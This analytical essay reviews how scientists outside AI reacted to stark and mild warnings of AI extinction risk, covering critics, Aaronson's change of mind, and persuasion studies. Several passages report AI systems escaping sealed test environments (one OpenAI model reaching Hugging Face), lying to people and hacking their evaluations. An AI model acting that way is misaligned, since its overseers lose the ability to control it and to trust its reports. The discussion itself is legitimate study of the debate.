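The May statement is close to a natural test because it lacked every feature of the extreme framing. If the editors still called such warnings fearmongering, they must have been objecting to something that the mild and stark versions share. They may have objected to the claim of extinction itself, to the signatories, or both. The editors complained that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate, and they found it odd that an industry would advertise its own product as lethal.

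The editorial is less informative about what scientists outside AI thought. The editors reported frustration among "AI researchers and ethicists", and the one person they quoted, Amba Kak, directs an institute that studies the social consequences of AI. Biologists and physicists read Nature, and many may have taken their opinion from it. If so, Yudkowsky's wording had little to do with their dismissal of the risk.

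Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), who study the ethics and regulation of technology at Oxford, had made the same objection two weeks before the statement appeared, in response to Hinton and the March letter. They asked people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. Hinton had given up a job at Google to speak, and he was talking about his own field, but they still did not see his warning as scientific.

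### Critics who want believers to go further

Some critics of the mild statement objected that it asked for too little. The day after it appeared, the education group fast.ai published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). It argued that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for their elimination.

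In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport criticized AI companies' warnings as "doom trolling". He imagined Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. If AI companies believe their own warnings, he argued, the only moral course is to stop and to try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to make a few shareholders richer.

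Newport's dilemma leaves out a third possibility. An executive may believe that the danger is real, that a rival will build the technology anyway, and that the outcome will be slightly better if his own company gets there first. This reasoning may be self-serving, but a person can hold it sincerely. Newport ridicules it with his joke about less cautious carmakers.

The dilemma does not apply to Yudkowsky, because he asked for everybody to stop and for governments to take control of the hardware, which is almost exactly what fast.ai's reply and Newport say a sincere believer would ask for. By contrast, a moderate who says that AI might kill everyone and then requests "a global priority" invites the suspicion that he does not mean it, particularly if he works for an AI company. It is unclear whether scientists mind insincerity more than extremism. Even a more consistent believer could not easily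 have won over Newport, who denies in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that anyone knows how to build superintelligence, or even that it is possible.

### Probabilities without a method

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue Ball's point about thin air more fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They distinguish three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer counts how often similar events happened in the past. An astronomer estimating the chance of an asteroid impact uses a well-tested physical model. A forecaster with neither has only personal judgement. There are no past extinctions by AI to count and there is no tested theory of superintelligence, so every P(doom) is a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

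They add that nobody can check whether a forecaster is any good at this. A rough calculation shows how bad the problem is. Suppose one forecaster gives every technology of this kind a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and another gives it 1 per cent. Each time humanity survives such a technology, the evidence shifts towards the second forecaster by a factor of

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

Humanity would have to survive 32 of them for the evidence to favour her by about twenty to one (1.1³² is about 21), and there has been at most one.

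This seems right, but it supports a low number no more than a high one. According to Axios, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic, calls any estimate of P(doom) a wild guess but also says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is itself an estimate. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it acts as if the probability were close to zero, and it has no better method for reaching that figure than Hubinger had for his.

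The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly made a similar reply to Nature's editors. Both have directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so they had an interest in the matter. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price and Connelly cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who warned about its rubber seals. NASA's managers were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure per 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. Price and Connelly suggest the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. They argue that Nature's editors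 could not possibly know that AI is safer than this, though they do not claim to know that it is riskier.

Their rule is sensible, but it is too strict to use on its own. NASA's target of one in 100,000, with a crew of seven, allows an average of 0.00007 deaths per launch. To keep expected deaths from AI equally low for eight billion people, the probability of extinction would have to be below about one in a hundred trillion. Nobody could show that the risk from anything is that low, and a determined pessimist could invent any number of disasters that fail the test. The rule therefore needs a further principle for deciding which dangers deserve consideration.

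Price and Connelly argue that we should listen to experts, and this is their main disagreement with the critics. They point out that many leading AI scientists are worried. Ball replies that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and Kak told Nature's editors that the industry was using its letters to draw boundaries around who counts as an expert. Price and Connelly concede that the case is less clear-cut than Challenger, where the worried engineers had designed the part that failed. A person who builds language models knows a good deal about how they behave in training but does not necessarily know how a conflict between people and machines would go, which is also Marcus's point about war.

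These objections damage an extreme estimate of 99.5 per cent more than an estimate of 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI lab a P(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as if an aircraft maker had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Someone who admits to having neither statistics nor a tested theory can still use 10 per cent to express ignorance, but giving a figure of 99.5 per cent implies knowledge. If the case for doom needed five independent steps, each would have to be about 99.9 per cent certain to give that result. With 95 per cent confidence in each step, the total would be only 77 per cent.

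Yudkowsky would reject this way of counting. He thinks survival requires several things to go right on the first attempt, so multiplying the probabilities lowers the odds of survival rather than the odds of doom. The choice between these two ways of counting is a large part of the disagreement, and no general objection to probabilities can settle it. A physicist who has seen only the final number can't know that this choice exists.

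### Claims that nobody can test

Osborne told Business Insider that apocalyptic stories persist partly because they are difficult to falsify. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society in Switzerland and Germany, make the same charge in the largest academic critique. Their review covered 81 peer-reviewed papers mainly about existential risk from AI, drawn from a search of two databases in September 2024. They found the literature fragmented and full of bold, often unsubstantiated claims. They wrote that the futures it describes can be neither proven nor disproven, and that readers can only judge how plausible they are.

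They also criticised the rhetoric, such as talk of AI "going rogue" or "gaining the upper hand". But they deliberately excluded blogs, books and magazine articles, and they searched a year before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Their main evidence therefore comes from academic journals, where authors tend to write more soberly than Yudkowsky did in TIME. This is another sign that such critics object to warnings even when they are toned down.

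Some of their criticisms do not apply to Yudkowsky. Several of the papers they reviewed define dangerous AI as conscious or sentient, and one predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Yudkowsky's argument does not require AI to be conscious, since a system can pursue a goal competently without feeling anything. They also get some of the politics wrong. They list the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who helped make extinction risk central to American policy, but he is one of the loudest opponents of the idea.

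In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accused Yudkowsky and Soares of making unfalsifiable claims. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they are not outside scientists. They were responding to people who say that their work will destroy the world.

The charge is partly correct, since nobody would be left to confirm the prediction. But scientists accept other forecasts that they cannot test directly. No one has tested whether a large nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, so climate scientists test parts of the question, such as how soot rises and how long it stays in the atmosphere. Parts of the case that AI could cause extinction can also be tested, such as whether AI systems acquire goals their makers did not intend and whether they try to get around restrictions.

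The two sides disagree about what the tests show. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing a model in a supposedly sealed environment when the model got out and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Coxon pointed to this episode when CNN asked him how AI could lead to human extinction. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, saw it as a case of poor security. Ball reports her saying that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet, and that the operators could have turned the model off at any time. Newport compared the episode to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one of them would finish the course.

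Both readings could be true, since OpenAI could have been careless with a model that was also inclined to get around obstacles. But if each side can explain the same event so easily, an outside scientist can reasonably ask both what evidence would count against their views.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay that the neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards wrote with three colleagues, grants for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive. It then describes checkpoints on any path from there to extinction, which would show when the hypothetical risk had become pressing. This turns a dispute about plausibility into one about observations, which ought to appeal to scientists. Yudkowsky objects that a laboratory might pass the critical point without noticing, and that by then it would be too late to respond. But his objection also makes his forecast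 harder to test, and a scientist who already suspects him of telling unfalsifiable stories will take it as confirmation.

### Does doom talk distract from present harms?

Nearly all these critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Ball's examples include fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child pornography, and Osborne's include badly paid data workers and the energy that data centres use. A philosophical paper from March 2026, *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, lists this distraction argument among the three most common. It names Mitchell, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among those who have used it, a group that agrees on little else about the AI industry.

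The usual reply is that people can worry about two things at once. Price and Connelly compared the objection to saying that people must stop walking to chew gum. They argued that the two kinds of risk are connected, since an AI product that damages its users' mental health would leave a society less able to cope with every other threat. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers in AI, likewise suggested that work on present problems could help prevent extinction. These arguments show that the two concerns are compatible, but not that people have enough attention for both in practice, which would need to be measured.

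*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and the rest read headlines about its benefits. They then said how much various dangers of AI concerned them.

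The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. With so many participants, a substantial loss of concern would have been hard to miss, so the simplest version of the distraction argument, that fear of extinction displaces other fears, looks wrong. The result also counts against the view that extinction talk backfires on the general public, since the headlines had their intended effect.

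The experiments do not test the kind of distraction that concerned Nature's editors, who wrote that "governments and regulators in particular" should not let the story distract them. A survey of individuals who each read a few headlines cannot detect competition for ministers' time, legislative debate or space on a newspaper's front page. Hoes and Gilardi also did not study scientists, and their participants read headlines rather than a page of argument for airstrikes.

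The evidence on whether extinction warnings distract governments from present harms is anecdotal and mixed. Bareis and colleagues mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech in September 2023. They also cite a Californian bill that would have made companies liable for catastrophes caused by models that do not yet exist. But the Nature editors reported that the European Parliament had approved the AI Act earlier in the month they were writing, when extinction was in the news almost weekly. The act addressed a present harm by banning the police from using live facial recognition in public places. In the United States, the federal government has tried to limit regulation of AI by the states, according to Business Insider's report on Osborne, which is hard to attribute to too much fear of extinction.

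Marcus makes a different and more serious accusation, that a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He thinks that each time someone warns that AI will kill everybody, investors conclude that it must be very capable and "toss in billions more". Warnings could backfire in this way without lowering anyone's estimate of the risk. But Marcus offers no evidence that separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products, which attracted investors by themselves once hundreds of millions of people were using them. If he is right, moderates are as much to blame as Yudkowsky, and perhaps more so, because investors are more likely to listen to Hinton or Amodei than to someone who wants to shut the industry down.

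### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The dispute over Yudkowsky's language became more serious in April 2026. According to an account that Myers quotes, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan on 10 April for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Less than two days later they arrested two more people for allegedly firing a gun at the house from a car. Earlier that week someone had fired 13 shots into the front door of an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for a new data centre, and left a sign against data centres under the doormat.

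Reporters found from the first suspect's online posts that he read Yudkowsky. The same account says little is known about the motives of the other two suspects or the politics of whoever shot at the councilman's door. People in the AI industry blamed "doomers" for the violence, but the writer whom Myers quotes blamed the industry. He argued that its executives have said for years that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity, and that anyone who believes them could think it rational to use force. He added that most of the anger comes from lost jobs, higher electricity bills and inequality. Myers thought the charge against the executives was fair.

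The airstrike proposal does not bear directly on any of this. Yudkowsky had distinguished lawful from unlawful force since 2023, and he did so again in his essay of 13 April, three days after the first arrest. A man who throws a petrol bomb at a house has ignored that distinction. But the distinction matters most to people who trust governments to act, and Yudkowsky had also told his readers that he expected governments to fail and everyone to die. Someone who believes both predictions has less reason to rely on the law.

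If there is a link, it probably comes from the claim that doom is certain, not from the passage on airstrikes. The writer Myers quotes assumes the same mechanism when he blames the executives, although they give much lower probabilities. One suspect's reading list is very weak evidence for either version, since a great many people have read Yudkowsky and hardly any have attacked anyone.

The attack matters to outside scientists mainly because it associates the argument with a crime. Myers responded to it by calling people who cite Yudkowsky deranged, but he already had a low opinion of them, and he went on to say that the nonsense from Yudkowsky's circle was not the real danger. A biologist with no opinion on the subject might be less willing to consider the argument after first encountering it in a crime report.

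## Which sceptical scientists came round, and what do they credit?

Becker, Osborne, Myers and Ball still dismiss the risk. Some other scientists no longer do, and a few have explained why. The best documented case is Scott Aaronson, the theoretical computer scientist who invited Soares to Texas. He has blogged about superhuman AI since 2008, so readers can check his later recollections against what he wrote at the time.

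### Aaronson's first dismissal

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson gave five reasons not to spend his life worrying about superhuman AI. Researchers would first have to answer much easier questions, which they could not yet do. Distant goals often turn out to be the wrong goals. A few clever people were already thinking about the subject, so there was less need for others to join them. The Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to suggest that humanity may be near its end, made him wary of predictions of a glorious future. His own experience of AI, which included programming robot footballers at Cornell, suggested that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away.

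None of these is a complaint about alarmism. Aaronson was arguing that Ray Kurzweil was too optimistic in expecting technology to bring eternal life by about 2045. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. This argument was good and didn't mention extinction, but it didn't persuade Aaronson either.

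Aaronson and Yudkowsky later recorded a video dialogue. In the comments on *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, one reader objected to Yudkowsky's condescending, "isn't it obvious that I'm right" manner and held it against the subject, calling the whole debate pointless. Aaronson admitted that this manner sometimes bothered him too, but he refused to ignore people just for sounding like know-it-all children, partly because others had often treated him that way. He added that scientists probably sound just as exasperated when they explain evolution to creationists.

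### Orthodox and Reform

By November 2022 Aaronson was nearly halfway through a year at OpenAI, where he worked on safety. The year became two, so from this point on he is only a partial outsider. In *Reform AI Alignment* he borrowed the names of two branches of Judaism to divide people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky and MIRI were "Orthodox". Aaronson counted himself as "Reform", along with a large share of safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences, including these five:

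| | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | An AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them | The same, but at least as much people who use AI as a weapon |
| Speed | Hours or days | A slow train wreck, visible decades ahead |
| Safety research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to test ideas |
| The general public | Mostly unable to understand | Must be won over |
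| Mainstream science | Too slow to react in time | Must be won over |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI 2027 forecast, replied in the comments that the Orthodox would love to have mainstream scientists on board, but he doubted that science could change quickly enough. The point about the public also soon looked wrong, since Yudkowsky was writing for TIME's readers four months later.

Aaronson gave the moderates a separate name from Yudkowsky's camp, which let him take the risk seriously without accepting near-certain doom. But he had known Yudkowsky's circle for well over a decade, whereas a chemist who has read one headline doesn't know that there is a moderate camp.

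### March 2023, before and after the TIME article

In early March 2023, Aaronson explained the origin of his much-quoted 2 per cent figure in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He had written earlier that he might accept a 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for his P(doom), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low.

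Aaronson then adopted the number, but only as the rough probability, about 2 per cent, that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race about as likely, or even more likely, to play such a role in saving humanity. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century far above 2 per cent, and expected AI to be involved in it somehow. His 2 per cent and Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent are therefore estimates of different things.

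Aaronson's main intellectual doubt was about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. On this view, a mind far beyond Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. Aaronson accepted that such a mind was possible but thought it would be hard to produce, because learning tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities. He cited the Second World War, which he thought the Allies won partly because their cause attracted better scientists. This is weak evidence about machines, as he partly conceded, and it leaves out the Soviet Union, where excellent physicists worked under Stalin.

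He also gave an emotional reason. Fearing an alien because it is clever reminded him of the bullies who had tormented him at school. Yudkowsky could not have removed this objection by changing his wording, since even in a mild warning he would be asking people to fear something because it is cleverer than they are.

Aaronson responded to both the TIME article and the pause letter within days, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He told his readers plainly about the military strikes and the nuclear passage, without expressing outrage. He called Yudkowsky's position "intellectually consistent" and found the passage about the child's lost tooth rather moving.

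The milder letter, which called for a six-month pause, puzzled Aaronson. He asked its signatories whether they would also have paused the printing press, why they wanted six months and not six weeks or six years, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether they had been ridiculing GPT as a "stochastic parrot" until the week before. He said Yudkowsky could easily answer all four questions. One signatory, a friend in academic AI who had long been sceptical of doom, told Aaronson that each new model made his papers on the previous one obsolete, and Aaronson concluded that six months might not save civilisation but would give researchers just enough time to get a paper into a conference.

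He signed nothing because he saw too many gaps in the story that led from a training run to the death of his children. As an OpenAI researcher, he had an obvious interest in the answer, though he said he spoke only for himself and that some colleagues wanted to slow down. He wrote that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to change his mind.

Aaronson, the best-documented case among outside scientists, read Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal the week it appeared and neither accepted it nor recoiled from it. His response is weak evidence of how scientists new to the subject reacted, because he had heard Yudkowsky predict the end of the world for fifteen years and cannot have been very surprised by another such warning.

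### What Aaronson credits

In 2025 Aaronson read a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and wrote a post that shares its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said that around 2008 he had agreed with most of his computer science colleagues that worries about AI risk were "comically premature", given how primitive AI was and how many other crises the world faced. Now he was fully convinced that governments should be more cautious about AI, and that citizens should press them if they were not. He wished he had reached this view sooner, without needing "empirical reality, plus superb writing" to convince him.

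He put the reality first in that phrase and spent more of the post on it. He called the abilities of systems such as ChatGPT and AlphaFold the greatest scientific surprise of his life. He wrote that AIs had begun to lie to people in pursuit of a goal and to hack the tests used to measure them, as Yudkowsky had warned decades earlier. He added that AI companies were racing one another and dropping their promises about safety.

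The arguments persuaded him only in part. He still doubted that intelligence and goals are independent in practice, and was about to debate Soares on that point. When he read the book's scenario of an AI releasing self-replicating nanotechnology, he felt sure its authors had overlooked practical obstacles. The measures he named in the comments, more safety research and more regulation for safety and transparency, fall far short of the worldwide ban in the book.

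Aaronson was glad that Soares had, as he saw it, "sanded down the infamously brusque rough edges" of Yudkowsky's prose. The book's claims are about as confident as the TIME article's and its proposals about as drastic, so the main change is the softer tone. This suggests that a gentler delivery helps even with a sympathetic reader, but it doesn't show how much. Aaronson also thought the book owed much of its clarity to current events, which had supplied real examples for arguments that used to be abstract. He could hardly have separated the effect of the writing on him from that of the news.

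In 2026 Aaronson barely mentioned the writing when he explained his change of mind. In March he said people should stop dismissing AI forecasts for sounding like science fiction, as he once had. In August he noted that AIs had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers, though so far only to cheat on evaluations. In September an OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Aaronson responded with *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, in which he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that "you and I were wrong about it".

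He did not say that Yudkowsky was right about near-certain extinction. He also agreed with people who think that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet. But he thought this no longer mattered, because people could now read the front page instead of having to trust arguments and extrapolations. He compared the sceptic to a Jew who is asked to accept Christ only after Christ has returned. His case shows that a scientist can dislike the way someone delivers a warning for years and still come much closer to accepting it.

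Aaronson did write in 2025 that Yudkowsky's early warnings may have hastened what Yudkowsky feared. He argued that Yudkowsky had played a direct part in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI by drawing the attention of people like Elon Musk and Google's founders to powerful AI. That would be a disaster for Yudkowsky's cause, but it would have happened because some listeners believed half of his message, not because scientists rejected it.

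### Hofstadter's slower change

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is another partial outsider, since he has worked on AI since the 1970s but not on machine learning. In a podcast interview in mid-2023, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He attributed the change in his views to machines' progress from playing chess and Go to translating and finally to answering difficult questions fluently.

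Hofstadter's view had begun to change much earlier. In May 2014 he told about twenty engineers at Google that he was terrified, according to *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Its author is his former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who blamed OpenAI's escaped model on poor security. Hofstadter had once predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Then a program called EMI composed a mazurka that many of the staff at a leading music school mistook for Chopin.

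In 2014, Hofstadter feared extinction less than the possibility that creativity and emotional depth would turn out to be simple tricks. Kurzweil's forecasts also disturbed him, though he doubted them, and he organised two conferences to discuss them. Mitchell read Kurzweil too, but she found his books largely ridiculous and did not worry. Kurzweil promises paradise, so their reactions don't test the effect of doom warnings, but they do show that an extreme forecast can trouble one scientist for decades without convincing him and leave a close colleague unworried.

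### Physicists and mathematicians in 2026

The physicist Mike Winer left the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to work full-time at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. In *ai chased me from academia* (2026), he traces the move to a Twitter thread about Sydney, Microsoft's erratic GPT-4 chatbot. The thread convinced him that AI would overtake people. At first he was mainly afraid of losing the work he loved, and he had something close to a breakdown.

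A friend at the Center then gave him a reading list and he began to visit. In 2025 he multiplied his guesses for the chance that each step of the Center's plan would succeed, and got 8.5 per cent for the whole plan. He took this as a reason to give up, until another visitor pointed out that an 8.5 per cent chance of protecting everyone on Earth is a very big deal. He neither credits nor blames stark warnings. He seems to have been drawn in by meeting impressive people who had a plan he could contribute to, which fits the finding that frightening messages work better when they offer people something to do.

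In July 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, the Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, rapid progress in AI had made him worried about safety, and he wanted to use his new publicity to steer others towards it. Neither he nor Winer is known to have ridiculed the risk beforehand, so they are not clear examples of sceptics who changed their minds.

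These men probably came round partly because they work in mathematics and theoretical physics. AI began to solve open problems in those fields in 2026, and Aaronson says dozens of his colleagues have turned to alignment. Comparable accounts by biologists are hard to find. Not every alarmed mathematician is worried about extinction, though. Twenty-five Fields Medallists signed an open letter after the Navier–Stokes result, but the letter is mainly a defence of human understanding as the purpose of mathematics.

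### Did the early warnings do harm?

Extreme warnings seem unlikely to have done lasting harm in Aaronson's case. His stated reasons for scepticism in 2008 were about timing and priorities, and he kept talking to Yudkowsky for years. The idea also seems to have stayed with him until events revived it. He describes the new systems as "signs and wonders that Eliezer foretold", whereas someone who heard the forecast only in 2026 might suspect Yudkowsky of fitting his story to the news.

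But coming round does not by itself prove that an early warning was harmless. Suppose a scientist would have put the risk at 2 per cent, and a stark warning annoyed her into saying 1 per cent. Suppose also that later events are fifty times likelier if the warning is right than if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds by fifty gives

1 : 49 → 50 : 49, or about 51 per cent,

1 : 99 → 50 : 99, or about 34 per cent.

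Suppose an extreme warning backfires and lowers a scientist's estimate of the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. She then sees events that are 50 times likelier if the risk is real than if it isn't, which raises her estimate to 34 per cent. Everybody would call her a convert, but without the warning she would have reached 51 per cent, so a one-point drop has grown into a gap of 17 points. Only much stronger evidence would nearly close that gap. If the events were a thousand times likelier, she would reach 91 per cent instead of 95.

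Scientists cannot reliably report what changed their minds. Aaronson is unusually candid, but his account of his old scepticism varies. In a 2008 post he gave five reasons for it. In 2025 he added that he had followed his colleagues. In September 2026 he recalled that sceptics like him had expected clear warning signs, such as AIs escaping containment, and had promised to panic when those came, but he set no such condition in the 2008 post. All of this may be true, but the last version makes his change of mind look most consistent. Scientists also have a reason to credit evidence, since that is more respectable than admitting that their friends' views changed or that someone warning of AI doom used to annoy them.

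The sample is a worse problem, because people whom the airstrike proposal put off for good rarely write essays about it as converts do. Winer's essay also invites readers to apply for jobs at the Center, so he had a reason to make his change of mind sound attractive.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has seen the same events and has not come round. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, another contributor to AI 2027, challenged him to a public debate. Alexander wrote in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that Pinker had declined to debate in person and had instead listed reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". The next month Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

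## What happened when researchers were shown stark and mild material?

Aaronson cannot say how much of his change of mind came from good writing and how much from the news. To separate the two, researchers have to ask people for their views just before and just after a warning, or randomly assign people different warnings. A few have done this for AI risk. Most of their participants did not change their minds, and those who did usually moved towards the warning. Nobody found clear evidence that warnings backfired, but most of the studies were too small to detect a modest backfire effect. Almost all the participants were AI researchers or members of the public, so this is only indirect evidence about scientists in other fields.

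### A Harvard audience hears the stark version

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a public lecture at Harvard. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's reactions in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him on stage for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

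About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same poll before and after. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", for how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Soares's own estimate is 95 per cent if current trends continue, so the average moved about a seventh of the way to his.

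In all, 54 people stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If moves in either direction were equally likely, at least 29 of 35 would go up only about once in 17,000 tries. The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | Up | Same | Down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
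| A great deal | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all before, and moved up.)

A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares might point to the experts, but only two of the ten moved. If each was as likely to go up as down, the chance that both would go down is

½ × ½ = ¼.

At least five experts would have had to move, all of them downwards, for the result to pass the usual test of significance (½⁵ is about 3 per cent). It is also unremarkable that no expert moved up. Among people who had heard a great deal, 22 per cent moved up, and if the experts had the same chance, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that none of the ten moved up (0.78¹⁰).

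Even if the two downward moves were more than chance, they might not be a backfire. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. In that case, the experts moved because Kestin persuaded them, not because they recoiled from Soares. They had also labeled themselves experts, and nobody checked whether they worked on AI.

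The poll also tested whether a stark speaker damages the moderate case, using the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share of the audience who strongly agreed with it rose from 73 to 85 per cent after an hour with Soares. Critics fear the opposite effect, that people who reject his certainty will reject the moderates too.

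But this audience was unusually receptive, since people who find the book's title absurd presumably did not attend. Before the talk, 57 per cent of the audience already put the risk at 40 per cent or higher, whereas the median AI researcher in 2023 said 5 per cent. A claim of 95 per cent is half as far from a starting estimate of 50 per cent as from one of 5 per cent. Within the audience, people's starting estimates did not significantly predict who changed their estimate, which is weak evidence against the idea that listeners who start furthest from a claim react against it.

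There was also no control group. People who had just heard an hour of argument about extinction may have felt they ought to give a higher number, although the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and some may have left because they were annoyed. If 24 of them had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, decreases would have outnumbered increases. That seems unlikely, but the data can't exclude it. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper.

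Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the 25 people from universities and the other 64. With groups of that size, the shares who moved up would have had to differ by more than 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant. The 25 included undergraduates and university staff. Only eight were faculty members or academic researchers, and the poll did not record their field. Another 23 people worked in science outside universities. The audience therefore probably included a fair number of outside scientists, but the results don't show how those scientists responded.

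### Does it matter which warning researchers read?

The Harvard audience heard only one version of the argument, so a milder speaker might have moved them further. Comparing versions requires assigning them at random, as Field (2025) did in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academic researchers, and roughly a tenth worked on AI safety.

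Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four texts, and rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, a co-author of the best-known AI textbook, summarises why people worry that AI will not do what they want;
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by the software pioneer Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies;
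- a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a news story from WIRED about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI and served as the baseline.

After reading, participants were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to think technical researchers should worry about them, but the shifts were too small to establish that any text had an effect. Participants found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, though the differences between texts were not statistically significant either.

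Field took the similar reactions to such different texts as a sign that AI researchers hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. That may be right, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, which is about 22 per text. If n is the number of people per text and s is the standard deviation of their changes, the smallest difference between two texts that an experiment will usually detect is about

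2.8 × s × √(2/n).

Before the reading, answers about whether the risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19. If the answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes (s) would be about 0.75, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.6 points. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe changed the public's answers by only 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Field would probably not have detected an effect that small among AI researchers who read Aschenbrenner, or a backfire of the same size.

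Some participants were irritated. When Field asked what was most implausible or problematic about the reading, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another compared a text's reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's habit of extrapolating computer power until it equals a brain, and a third objected that a scientist cannot simply extend a trend line. These readers sound much like the critics who write essays. Yet the average reader of these texts shifted slightly towards concern, if at all, so the angriest comments alone would have given the wrong impression.

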